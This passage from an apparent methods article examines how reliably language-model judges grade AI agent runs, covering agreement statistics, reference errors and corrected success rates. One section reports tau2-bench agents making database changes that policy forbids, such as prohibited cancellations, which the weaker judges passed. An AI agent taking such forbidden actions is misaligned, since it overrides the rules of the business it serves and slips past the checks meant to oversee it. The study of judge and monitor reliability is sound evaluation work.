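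This is weak evidence that longer steps cause false alarms, since the agents differ in many other ways. The annotators reviewed only flagged steps, so the data can't show whether the judges missed more real errors in longer steps.

### Noisy output is a separate problem

Judges may disagree about an agent because its output is incoherent rather than long. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, study chatbot replies that offer comfort instead of the practical help a user asked for. The replies are single messages, not agent runs. GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2 judged 230 replies from each of seven model versions. The table shows three of these versions, with raw agreement recalculated from kappa and AC1.

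| Graded model | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, before instruction training | about 72% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| OLMo-2 7B, after preference training | about 85% | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | about 90% | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Raw agreement and AC1 vary greatly, but kappa hardly changes, because the judges agree most often on the models whose replies seldom fail. Kappa ranges from 0.46 to 0.59 across all seven versions, and with 230 replies per version, much of that range could be sampling error.

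Ariel and Laban attribute the modest overall agreement to the judges' different verdict rates (GPT-4.1 failed 30.9% of replies and Kimi-K2 failed 20.4%) and to noise from the untrained models, meaning text that is incoherent or isn't a reply at all. The rubric is designed for models that can follow instructions, so it gives judges little guidance on such text, whatever its length.

They examined length separately, in a larger set of replies graded by people. Models that wrote longer replies tended to make the error less often (a correlation of −0.56). This result concerns the quality of the replies, but they do not report whether the judges agreed less on long ones.

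Their rubric includes a test for padding. Graders mentally delete every purely supportive sentence and decide whether the rest is still a useful reply. The judges did not do this well. On a separate sample of 191 replies, weighted kappa between the judges' average and that of two outside human raters was 0.49 for this question, compared with 0.72 for whether the reply recognised the constraints on the user's goal. On the deletion question, the two raters agreed with each other much more closely, at 0.79, than the judges agreed with them.

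## Agreement with humans, with programs and with other judges

The meaning of a kappa value depends on who or what gave the other set of verdicts. Agreement with people measures how well a judge reproduces a human reading of success, while agreement with a program measures how well it reproduces a fixed rule, which may be stricter or narrower than what a user would want. Two language models may agree because both are right or because both overlook the same thing. When one judge grades the same run twice, agreement between its verdicts measures only repeatability, since the judge can make the same mistake both times.

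### One set of runs, four scorers

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared several kinds of scorer on tau2-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes the records of an airline or a shop under a written policy. Two agents attempted 90 tasks repeatedly, with and without added safeguards, which produced 2,160 conversations. Im scored each one in four ways:

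- The benchmark's native program compares the final database and the agent's actions with a reference solution.
- A GPT-4.1 mini judge reads the transcript and the log of tool calls.
- The same judge reads them again with the policy document.
- A simple check compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

The judge graded every conversation twice and gave the same verdict on 98.2% of them, but it matched the native program on only 56.2%. The published counts give the full table.

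| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program: pass | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| Program: fail | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |
| Total | 2,065 | 95 | 2,160 |

Kappa between the judge and the program is 0.07. The program's verdicts are almost balanced, so skew isn't the cause of the low kappa, and J is just as low at 0.06. The judge passed 99% of the runs that the program passed and 92% of the runs that the program failed.

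A judge that passes nearly everything will often repeat its verdicts by chance. If this judge had assigned verdicts at random, at the same rates, its two rounds would still have matched about 90% of the time. Kappa between the two rounds is about 0.82, so even its rare failing verdicts were fairly stable, but they had little relation to the program's verdicts.

To find out which scorer was wrong, Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations without seeing any scorer's verdict. They decided separately whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. They then settled their disagreements. Im also gave the labelled conversations to GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. The table uses the labels for task correctness, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations. Everything in it except raw agreement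 and the last column is recalculated from the published error shares.

| Scorer | Raw agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa | Forbidden changes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native program | 82% | 80% | 84% | 0.63 | 0 of 11 |
| Simple check | 77% | 97% | 50% | 0.49 | 0 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58% | 97% | 8% | 0.05 | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 62% | 100% | 13% | 0.14 | 11 of 11 |
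| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 77% | 70% | 0.46 | 6 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58% | 26% | 100% | 0.23 | 0 of 11 |

The native program came closest to the human labels, though it wrongly failed a fifth of the good runs. GPT-4.1 mini without the policy document and GPT-5.6 Sol with it had the same raw agreement, but GPT-4.1 mini passed almost every bad run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed three quarters of the good ones. Adding the policy document hardly affected GPT-4.1 mini but made GPT-5.6 Sol far too strict. The sample is small, so the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy document and the simple check could be due to chance.

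The last column counts conversations in which the agent changed the database when it should have refused. In a typical case, a customer asks for a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. The agent cancels the reservation anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the judge passes the run. When GPT-4.1 mini received complete transcripts instead of shortened ones, it still passed 10 of the 11 conversations without the policy and all 11 with it, so missing text was not the main reason.

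The simple check was bound to catch all 11 forbidden changes, because it fails every run in which the agent makes a change when the task called for none. Im counted a change as forbidden only if it met that condition and the annotators also rejected the decision. The check is weaker on changes that the task did call for. It missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions about the database that the annotators found, and in 25 of those 29 the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

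No scorer did well on policy compliance. In the main comparison, the scorers agreed with the human labels 60% to 67% of the time, while a program that always answered "compliant" would have agreed 69% of the time.

### A program as the reference in AgentJudgeBench

*AgentJudgeBench* uses a program as its main reference because people could not label hundreds of thousands of verdicts. Each of its 3,808 synthetic tasks contains a request, a list of available tools and a correct sequence of two to five tool calls. An agent writes its whole plan at once, without running anything. The program scores the plan between 0 and 1 on four aspects: the choice of tools, the names of their arguments, the order of the calls and how much of the request they cover. Six judges graded plans from five agents on the same aspects, giving each aspect 0, 0.5 or 1. They did this twice, once with the correct sequence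 in view and once without it.

The benchmark's accuracy measure, called alignment, is 100% minus the average gap between the judge's score and the program's. The benchmark creates its three difficulty levels by rewriting the request in vaguer words while keeping the correct calls the same, so the results by difficulty don't show how well judges score longer trajectories.

The judges' figures in the table below are averages over all 30 pairings of judge and agent. The last column is for a program that gives every plan full marks, so its alignment is the agents' average score.

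| Request | Judges with reference answer | Judges without | Full marks for every plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.9% | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| Medium | 85.8% | 86.5% | 84.6% |
| Hard | 80.9% | 78.6% | 75.5% |

*AgentJudgeBench* concludes that judges become less reliable as requests get harder, and that their reliability falls 1.5 times faster without a reference answer. But the score of the program that always gives full marks falls even faster. Agents make more mistakes on vague requests, which lowers the score of any judge that tends to give full marks, even if it is no worse at recognising mistakes. Judges without a reference answer score only two to three points higher than the program, while the best judge with a reference answer, QwQ-32B, scores three to seven points higher.

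### Why judges agreed more without the answer

The six judges also agreed with one another more often when they could not see the correct sequence. Average raw agreement across all pairs was 79.1% with the sequence and 92.6% without it, and average kappa was 0.42 with it and 0.56 without it.

*AgentJudgeBench* attributes the higher agreement to compressed verdicts, meaning scores bunched at the top of the scale. The prompt told the judges to give 1.0 unless they saw a clear structural violation, and without a reference answer showing the correct sequence, they saw few. For call order, the judges' alignment with the program ranged from 64% to 86% when they had the reference answer but only from 79% to 81% when they didn't. On hard requests, alignment with the program fell as the judges' agreement rose, whereas both would be expected to rise if the judges were converging on the truth. Combining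 all six judges on those requests was no better than using the best one alone, which suggests that they were making the same mistakes.

Compression explains the jump in raw agreement but not all of the rise in kappa. If the judges had only given top marks more often, chance agreement would have risen and kappa would normally have fallen. The average figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 64% to 83%, yet kappa rose too, so the judges must also have agreed more about which plans were faulty. Perhaps without a reference answer they flagged only blatant faults, which are easy to agree on. In that case, kappa rose partly because the judges ignored subtler faults.

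### Judges from the same family

Similar models can agree closely for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* asked judges to read 57 runs by a coding agent, 47 failed and 10 successful, and mark the first mistaken step or answer that there was none. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer for 52 runs. Each agreed with the older models GPT-5.5 and o3 on 9 to 16 runs, and the two older models agreed with each other on 21. Most runs had dozens of steps, so chance explains little of the agreement on particular steps.

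All of these models come from OpenAI, so the comparison is between generations and doesn't show how well judges from different companies agree. A shared name doesn't reliably predict agreement. GPT-6 Luna, a small model from the newer generation, matched GPT-5.5 on 24 runs and GPT-6.1 Sol on only 14.

Some of the disagreement arises because a judge can give different answers when it assesses the same run more than once. The researchers had each judge assess 20 of the runs three times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all three times for 19 of them and GPT-6.1 Sol for 15, compared with 6 for GPT-5.5 and 5 for o3.

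The study also tested the shared answers by restarting the agent before and after each marked step. For both GPT-6 judges, the agent's chance of success did not drop at 30 of the 46 steps they marked in failed runs. Both also found a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs, although the prompt defined a mistake as something that contributes to a wrong outcome. Their near-perfect agreement is therefore weak evidence that they found the cause of the failure.

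The same caution applies to panels of judges that vote. If two of three judges are nearly identical, they decide almost every verdict, and the third adds very little. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently agents complete tasks, compared a panel of three judges with a human on 75 runs. The human agreed with 93% of the 61 unanimous verdicts and 79% of the 14 split ones. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance. The panel was unanimous in four of its seven errors, so agreement among the judges did not rule out a mistake.

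### A perfect judge and an imperfect reference

Errors in the reference lower the kappa of a good judge. If the human labels in Im's study are correct, a judge that matched them on every conversation would have a kappa of only 0.63 with the native program. (This also means that the program's errors can't account for GPT-4.1 mini's 0.07.)

Reference errors lower kappa much more when successes are rare. Suppose a perfect judge grades 2,000 runs, and the reference mislabels 5% of the true passes and 5% of the true failures. If half the runs are true passes, raw agreement is 95% and kappa is 0.90. The next table shows the results when only 100 runs are true passes.

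| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: pass | 95 | 95 | 190 |
| Reference: fail | 5 | 1,805 | 1,810 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Raw agreement is still 95%, but chance agreement is 86.5%, so kappa falls to 0.63. Half of the reference's passes are now wrong, because it passes 95 of the 1,900 failures and 95 of the 100 successes. Anyone who trusted the reference would conclude that this perfect judge misses half of the successes.

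J also falls, from 0.90 to 0.50, although neither the judge nor the reference has become less accurate. J is independent of prevalence only if the reference labels are correct, so a team comparing judges across benchmarks most needs accurate labels where successes are rarest.

A judge that made exactly the same mistakes as the reference would have a kappa of 1, so the judge with the highest kappa can be the worse one. *AgentJudgeBench* gives an example of a reference penalising a defensible plan. In one task, an agent had to make two independent calls and then combine their results. It made the independent calls in the reverse of the reference order, so the program gave it 0.33 for ordering. QwQ-32B gave it 1, on the grounds that the order was logical.

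To check the program, an annotator reviewed its scores on 120 hard tasks and accepted 92.7% of them. That figure is probably somewhat high, because the annotator saw each score before deciding whether to accept it. Acceptance was lowest for argument names, at 82.5%, mostly because the program takes off marks for extra arguments that the tool allows. The corrections affect which judge looks best. On these tasks, QwQ-32B beats GPT-OSS-120B when the program is the reference (82.9% against 82.2%), but loses to it by five points when the corrected scores are the reference.

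### Human agreement as a yardstick

Since people make mistakes too, researchers often compare a judge's agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with each other. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, calls the reliability of its human reviewers the ceiling for interpreting the judge's results.

A judge can agree with people more closely than they agree with each other by making fewer mistakes. In Im's study, the two annotators agreed on task correctness in 84% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.69. If they were equally accurate, made independent errors and had balanced labels, a perfect judge would have a kappa of about 0.83 (the square root of 0.69) with each of them. *Trace2Eval* (2026), in which people and a judge grade the work of coding agents, reports that the judge exceeded the human average on some criteria, including the richness of a program's features.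 On complexity, however, the two annotators had a kappa of 0.41 with each other, and the judge's average kappa with them was −0.01.

The comparison also has to measure the judge and the annotators against the same kind of label. Suppose three annotators are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors on a balanced sample. Any two of them would have a kappa of 0.64, but a fourth rater with the same accuracy would have a kappa of 0.76 with the majority verdict of the three, because the majority is more accurate than any one person. A judge with a kappa of 0.70 against the majority label might therefore seem better than the annotators when it is worse. This is a reason to discount the comparison in MM-ToolSandBox, where the judge's kappa of 0.71 against the majority looks close to the 0.78 that Ma and colleagues report between individual annotators.

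*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) also reports a fairer comparison. Its judges' kappas with each of five experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, while the experts' kappas with one another on the question of memorisation ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. *BenGER* relies mainly on the alt-test, which checks whether a judge matches the remaining reviewers about as well as the reviewer it would replace does.

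Human agreement depends on the question as well as the annotators. Im's annotators had a kappa of 0.69 on task correctness, 0.48 on whether the agent was right to change the database, and 0.32 on policy compliance. *RideWay*'s annotators agreed on all 17 pairs in one check of which run was more efficient, but on only 78% in the hardest group. A judge's kappa on a mixed sample therefore can't be compared with human agreement on the hardest part of that sample.

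The kappa paradox also appeared between two human annotators on the policy question. After the first round of labelling, Im and the second annotator met to clarify the criterion. They decided that a conversation complied with the policy if its final state did, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake along the way. They then independently relabelled all 120 conversations. Raw agreement rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa fell slightly, from 0.317 to 0.306. AC1 nearly doubled, from 0.315 to 0.595.

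The published figures imply that in the second round both annotators called 76 conversations compliant, both found a violation in 13, and they disagreed on 31. In the first round, both had found a violation in at least 30. The new rule made violations rarer. The annotators' agreement on compliant conversations rose, but their agreement on violations fell from at least 59% to 46%. The change in kappa is too small to mean anything by itself, but it summarizes this result better than the large rise in AC1. The clearer rule did not give the benchmark a more dependable human standard for testing whether a judge can spot violations.

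### What is missing for long runs

Most of this evidence comes from short material. The correct version of each plan in *AgentJudgeBench* has at most five calls, and half of Im's labelled transcripts are under 12,000 characters, or a few pages. Lù and colleagues have no figure for agreement between independent annotators on the much longer recordings in AgentHorizon.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* suggests that finding an agent's first mistake is hard even for a careful reader. One person with a software background marked the first mistake in 30 failed runs, most of them longer than 50 steps. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same pages and instructions, gave the same answer for 15 of them. Neither reliably identified the cause of failure. The agent's chance of success did not drop at 5 of the 10 human-marked steps that the researchers could test.

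People may agree more on pass/fail verdicts than on individual steps, because steps are harder to mark, but that agreement could also be misleading. If two annotators both skim a long log and read only the ending closely, they may miss the same unrequested action in the middle, and both will mark a judge wrong for finding it. Agreement between people can serve as a standard for long runs only if the annotators had the time and evidence to check the whole run.

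## Estimating a judge's error rates and correcting benchmark scores

A benchmark team with trustworthy labels for some of its runs can measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then use them to correct the success rates it publishes. The correction is one line of algebra, but it works only if the team labels the right runs, and a hard benchmark needs many more labels than the one or two hundred in many validation studies.

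### Units, classes and groups

The judge's sensitivity must be measured on the same kind of verdict as the published score. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge for agents that handle transactions in live use. The judge recognised about a fifth of the failure patterns, but the correction requires its sensitivity on single conversation turns. One pattern may affect many turns or only one, so the two figures can differ widely. The paper therefore treats its estimate of a three- to sixfold undercount as an illustration rather than a measurement.

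The team also has to decide which verdict counts as positive. A success benchmark normally counts passes, while a safety benchmark may count violations. Switching the positive verdict swaps sensitivity and specificity and changes precision and F1, but J and kappa stay the same. Rao and Callison-Burch also recommend publishing the rates of abstentions and invalid answers, since a judge that abstains on difficult runs may look accurate on the rest.

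A judge's error rates can differ by run length and by agent, so the team should group the runs by both before sampling. For its human check, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* sampled 15 outputs from each of nine models for every type of score. A simple random sample might have come mostly from the models that produce many borderline answers.

### Why rare successes set the cost

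Suppose 5% of runs succeed and the judge recognises 80% of those successes. The table uses the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, to show how precisely a random sample would measure that 80% sensitivity. Review time assumes fifteen minutes per run, the pace of the AgentHorizon reviewers.

| Runs labelled | Review time | True passes expected | 95% interval for sensitivity |
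|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 hours | 10 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 600 | 150 hours | 30 | 0.63 to 0.90 |
| 2,000 | 500 hours | 100 | 0.71 to 0.87 |

The 600 runs would also contain about 570 failures, enough to place a specificity of 90% between 0.87 and 0.92. Sensitivity takes more labels to estimate because only the passes, about one label in twenty, contribute to it. If the team splits the 600 runs into three equal groups by run length, each group has about ten passes, and its sensitivity interval is again 0.49 to 0.94.

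### Enriched samples and their weights

One way to find more successes is to label extra runs that the judge passed. Suppose the judge from the skewed example grades 10,000 runs. It passes 1,350, of which 400 are true passes, and fails 8,650, of which 100 are true passes. The team labels 300 runs from each group and can expect these results:

| | True passes | True failures | Runs that each label represents |
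|---|---|---|---|
| 300 runs the judge passed | 89 | 211 | 4.5 |
| 300 runs the judge failed | 3.5 | 296.5 | 28.8 |

The sample contains about 92 true passes instead of 30, but its raw counts put sensitivity at 96% and specificity at 58%, when the correct values are 80% and 90%. Multiplying each count by its weight recovers the correct values. The weighted counts give 500 true passes, of which the judge passed 400, and 9,500 true failures, of which it failed 8,550.

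Even with weights, this design measures sensitivity slightly less precisely than 600 random runs would (a margin of error of about 17 points instead of 14). The estimate depends on finding three or four missed successes, each of which represents 29 runs. To find more of them, the team needs a clue other than the judge's verdict, such as a pass from a second judge.

The same labels are very good for estimating the success rate itself. Of the judge's passes, 29.6% are correct, and 1.2% of its fails are actually successes, so the estimated success rate is 0.135 × 29.6% + 0.865 × 1.2% = 5.0%, with a margin of about 1.3 points. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies this kind of estimate to outputs grouped by the model's stated confidence. The estimate remains valid even if the confidence values are poor, as long as outputs are sampled randomly within each group and the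 groups are weighted correctly.

How the team chose the runs determines which statistics need weights. Choosing runs by the judge's verdict distorts sensitivity and specificity but not precision. Including extra true passes, for example ones identified by a program's checks, distorts precision, raw agreement and kappa, but not sensitivity or specificity, provided the runs within each class are representative.

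### Labelling without the judge's verdict

People who can see a model's answer tend to accept it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators readily adopted labels suggested by GPT-4, and all five were more likely to agree when the suggestions were already filled in. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that suggested labels can make people less accurate when the model is wrong.

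A validation study is meant to find those cases. The judge is wrong on 30 of the 200 runs in the balanced table. If annotators who saw its verdicts accepted half of these errors, raw agreement would rise from 85% to 92.5% and kappa from 0.70 to 0.85.

*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gives a good example of a blind check. One annotator labelled 400 claims in shuffled order, with the same information as the judge but without its label, its reasoning or the name of the model under test. Even in blind labelling, annotators may change their standards as they work, which *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) calls criteria drift. Relabelling some early runs at the end would show how much their standards had changed.

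The team can then publish the four counts for each length group and agent, together with any sampling weights.

### Resampling tasks instead of runs

The intervals above assume that runs are independent. But benchmarks usually test several agents on the same tasks, or one agent several times, and runs of the same task tend to end the same way. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured this correlation in seven collections of runs and found values between 0.25 and 0.81 in six of them. With k runs per task and a correlation of ρ, the variance of a success rate grows by a factor of about 1 + (k − 1)ρ. One collection's 520 terminal runs come from only 13 tasks and carry about as much information as 30 independent runs.

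The sensitivity estimate is less certain when the judge repeats an error across successful runs of the same task. A judge that misunderstands a task's instruction, for example, may reject every success on that task. On a hard benchmark, the successes may also come from a handful of easy tasks, so 30 true passes can be much weaker evidence than 30 passes spread across many tasks.

A task-level bootstrap accounts for both kinds of correlation without estimating either. The team draws tasks at random with replacement until it has as many as the original sample, keeping all the labelled runs of each task it draws. It then recalculates sensitivity, specificity and any corrected score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each quantity form its interval. *ClawsBench* (2026) used this method for its success rates after measuring a correlation of 0.48 between attempts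 at the same task in a pilot.

Tasks may be related. The 84 tasks in *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents that program games, share 11 game worlds. Resampling worlds instead of tasks increased the standard errors by 6% on average, so its tasks were close to independent. Even so, with 16 attempts per task, the smallest difference the benchmark can reliably detect between a typical pair of models is 9.2 points, and judge errors would raise that threshold.

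### Correcting the reported success rate

The judge's pass rate is q = (1 − s0) + pJ, where p is the true success rate. Solving for p gives

p = (q + s0 − 1) / J.

The formula subtracts the pass rate the judge would report if no run succeeded, then divides by J because the judge's errors shrink true differences by that factor. In the skewed example, the judge reports a pass rate of 13.5%, and the correction gives (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 5%.

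Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval. The paper also shows that an uncorrected score is too high when the true rate is below (1 − s0) / (2 − s0 − s1) and too low when it is above. For the invented judge this threshold is 33%, so it overrates weak agents and underrates strong ones.

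If the reported rate is below the judge's estimated false-pass rate, the formula gives a negative answer, which Lee and colleagues replace with zero. *Catching One in Five* points out that when a judge is looking for violations, a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless human labels have established the judge's sensitivity. If the labels had shown a sensitivity of 20%, no flags in 600 independent runs would still be compatible with a true violation rate of about 2.5%.

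### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. If the judge graded n runs, and people labelled m1 true passes and m0 true failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·s0(1 − s0)/m0 + p²·s1(1 − s1)/m1] / J².

The first term shrinks as the judge grades more runs, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. Dividing by J² magnifies all three. Suppose half the runs succeed, the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, and people label 300 of each. Even if the judge grades an unlimited number of runs, the 95% margin of error is ±2 points when J is 0.9, ±4 points at 0.7, ±13 points at 0.3 and ±40 points at 0.1.

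In the skewed example, 600 random labels give a corrected pass rate of 5% with a margin of 3.5 points. About nine tenths of that variance comes from estimating specificity, because nearly all the runs are failures. Measuring sensitivity takes many random labels because passes are rare, but uncertainty in sensitivity has little effect on the corrected score at this prevalence. Splitting the 600 labels evenly between true passes and true failures would widen the margin to 4.6 points.

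Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the labels between failures and passes in a ratio that depends on the judge's reported rate and the two error rates. Here their rule gives about 4.5 failures per pass, but the variance formula gives the lowest variance at about 14. The rule assumes a nearly perfect judge, whose reported rate would be close to the true one. Random sampling gives 19 failures per pass, which is almost as good as the best ratio.

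They also describe a case where about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten points wide (their formula gives about 180 for each class). That case is unusually favourable because the corrected score is zero, so the lower half of the interval is cut off. If the same judge reported a 50% success rate, 200 labels would give an interval 21 points wide. In their test on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide and contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time.

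The interval also has to include the uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects for the errors of a judge that decides whether two reviewers made the same point about a scientific paper. The judge recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching ones. The correction uses a bootstrap that resamples whole papers and draws new values for both error rates in each of 10,000 repetitions. This method treats the labelled pairs as independent and assumes, without testing, that error rates measured on pairs that include an AI review also apply to pairs of human reviews.

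### When human labels alone are better

A team that has labelled 600 random runs could simply report the share that passed. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge would give a more precise estimate. A judge that is equally accurate on passing and failing runs never does so unless it is right more than 85% of the time. At 90% accuracy, its estimate is more precise when between 17% and 83% of runs succeed. The invented judge's estimate is never more precise than the human labels alone, and it is equally precise only when 43% of runs succeed. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to improve on the human labels, though GPT-4.1 mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

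This comparison understates how useful the judge is, because a team can combine the judge's verdicts with the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) study one way to do this, prediction-powered inference, in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The method takes the judge's pass rate on all runs and subtracts the amount by which the judge's pass rate exceeds the human pass rate on the labelled runs. A tuned version starts from the human pass rate and adjusts it for the difference between the judge's pass rates on all runs and on the labelled runs. The adjustment gets less weight when the judge is poor, and none if J is zero.

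The table shows the approximate 95% margin, in percentage points, for the invented judge with 600 labels and a very large number of graded runs.

| Method | 50% of runs succeed | 5% of runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Human labels alone | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Weighted sample, 300 labels per judge verdict | 2.9 | 1.3 |

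Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction formula in large samples, and the table shows the same. But on the hard benchmark, its untuned version is worse than ignoring the judge. The tuned version reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction equal to phi squared, which is about half when 50% of runs succeed but only a fifth when 5% do.

The proof assumes that the labelled runs are a random sample of the graded ones. Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the labelled and graded runs have different success rates. For example, the invented judge passes 45% of runs in the balanced sample, where the true rate is 50%. Adding the missing five points to the 13.5% it reports on the skewed benchmark gives 18.5%, although the true rate there is 5%. The correction formula still gives 5%, provided the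 judge's error rates are the same on both sets. A team that can label a random or properly weighted sample of its own runs should therefore use one of the last two methods in the table, and use the correction formula when its labels come from elsewhere.

### One correction for several groups

If a team applies the same correction to two agents, the specificity term cancels in the difference between their scores, so the corrected difference is the reported difference divided by J. A shared correction therefore cannot change which agent is ahead. If the reported lead exists because the judge's error rates differ between the agents, as with the terse and verbose agents, the correction enlarges that lead.

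In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on their answers to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's scores put it 12.7 points behind. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Applying a shared correction to both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. Correcting each model separately gave a difference near zero, but with an interval more than 110 points wide. Tuned prediction-powered inference, also using separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true value.

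Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models, but considers a small difference necessary, not sufficient, for using a shared correction. On maths questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost level. J can be the same for two agents even when the judge's sensitivity and specificity differ. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% for one agent, and the reverse for another, J is 0.70 for both. With equal true success rates, a shared correction would still give the first agent a lead of about 14 points. The team should compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

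Run length causes the same problem. In the step model, the judge labels 86.9% of 10-step runs and 1.5% of 300-step runs as free of violations, while the true figures are 90.4% and 4.9%. Pooling equal numbers of the two lengths gives a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 99%. A correction with these rates is exactly right for the pooled sample, but it changes the separate scores to 95.0% and 0.3%, both further from the truth than the uncorrected scores.

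Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates within each group, such as short and long responses, then correcting each group's score and averaging the results. This removes the bias if the judge's errors are stable within groups, but each group needs its own labels. New agents may also need their own labels. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* cites research on tau2-bench in which judges favoured the worse of two closely matched agents and recalibration did not transfer.

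### Certifying part of the grading

A team may also want to know which runs it can leave to the judge and which still need a person. In the method of Gan and colleagues, the judge scores how likely each run is to have succeeded. Runs that score below a cut-off fail automatically, and people review the rest. Gan and colleagues then certify, with 95% confidence, that the share of automatic failures that are really successes is no higher than a chosen limit, called the error budget.

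Gan and colleagues choose the cut-off by trying 40 values on labelled runs. For each value, they resample whole tasks many times and calculate the share of automatic failures that were really successes. A cut-off qualifies if this share stays within the budget in all but 0.125% of resamples, which is 5% divided by the 40 values tried. They use the qualifying cut-off that covers the most runs, then check it once on new tasks.

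With an error budget of 10%, a trained judge with four billion parameters could grade 29.7% of tau2-bench runs and 58.5% of the web runs from AgentRewardBench without human review. At six minutes per review, this saves about 30 and 59 hours per thousand runs. All of these automatic grades were failures, because the judge could not pass runs automatically within that budget on any collection. On new tasks, 1.2% and 2.7% of the automatic failures were wrong.

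GPT-5.6 Sol could grade more of the web runs, 70.4%, but none of the tau2-bench runs. Claude Sonnet 5 couldn't grade any tau2-bench runs either, though it returned a readable answer for only 741 of the 1,280 runs and the analysis left out the others. Rescaling a judge's scores can't help, because the certificate depends only on how the judge ranks the runs. No judge could take over any grading on code-repair tasks, where hidden tests decide the outcome and their results don't appear in the trajectory.

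Gan and colleagues compare their method with a simpler one that treats runs as independent. On a collection of simple web tasks, the simpler method certified 98% of grading at a 20% error budget, but its error rate exceeded that budget in 17.5% of task resamples instead of the guaranteed 5%. No other collection showed such a large failure, and the simpler method remained valid in all of their simulations. These results therefore support resampling tasks less strongly than the theoretical argument does.

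They also found that two numbers, available before training, predict how much grading a judge can take over. If b is the share of runs that succeed and A is the untrained judge's area under the curve, the predicted share is

1.08 × (1 − b) × (2A − 1) − 0.05.

For the web runs, b is 0.26 and A is 0.897, so the formula gives 58.5%, which matches the share actually achieved. When each collection was predicted from the other six, the formula explained 96% of the variation, compared with 47% for A alone. Seven collections are too few to establish the exact formula, but it makes sense for the base rate to matter, because when fewer runs succeed, a judge can fail more of them automatically before it uses up the budget.

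That also exposes a weakness in the certificate. The budget limits errors as a share of the automatic failures, so a method can meet it and still lose many of the true successes. In the collection where the simpler method certified 98% of grading, only 16% of runs succeeded, so failing every run would have stayed within the 20% budget while discarding every success. A team therefore also needs to know what share of the true successes it is losing. For the web runs, an error rate of 2.7% means losing about 6% of the successes, and the full 10% budget would have allowed a loss of more than a fifth.
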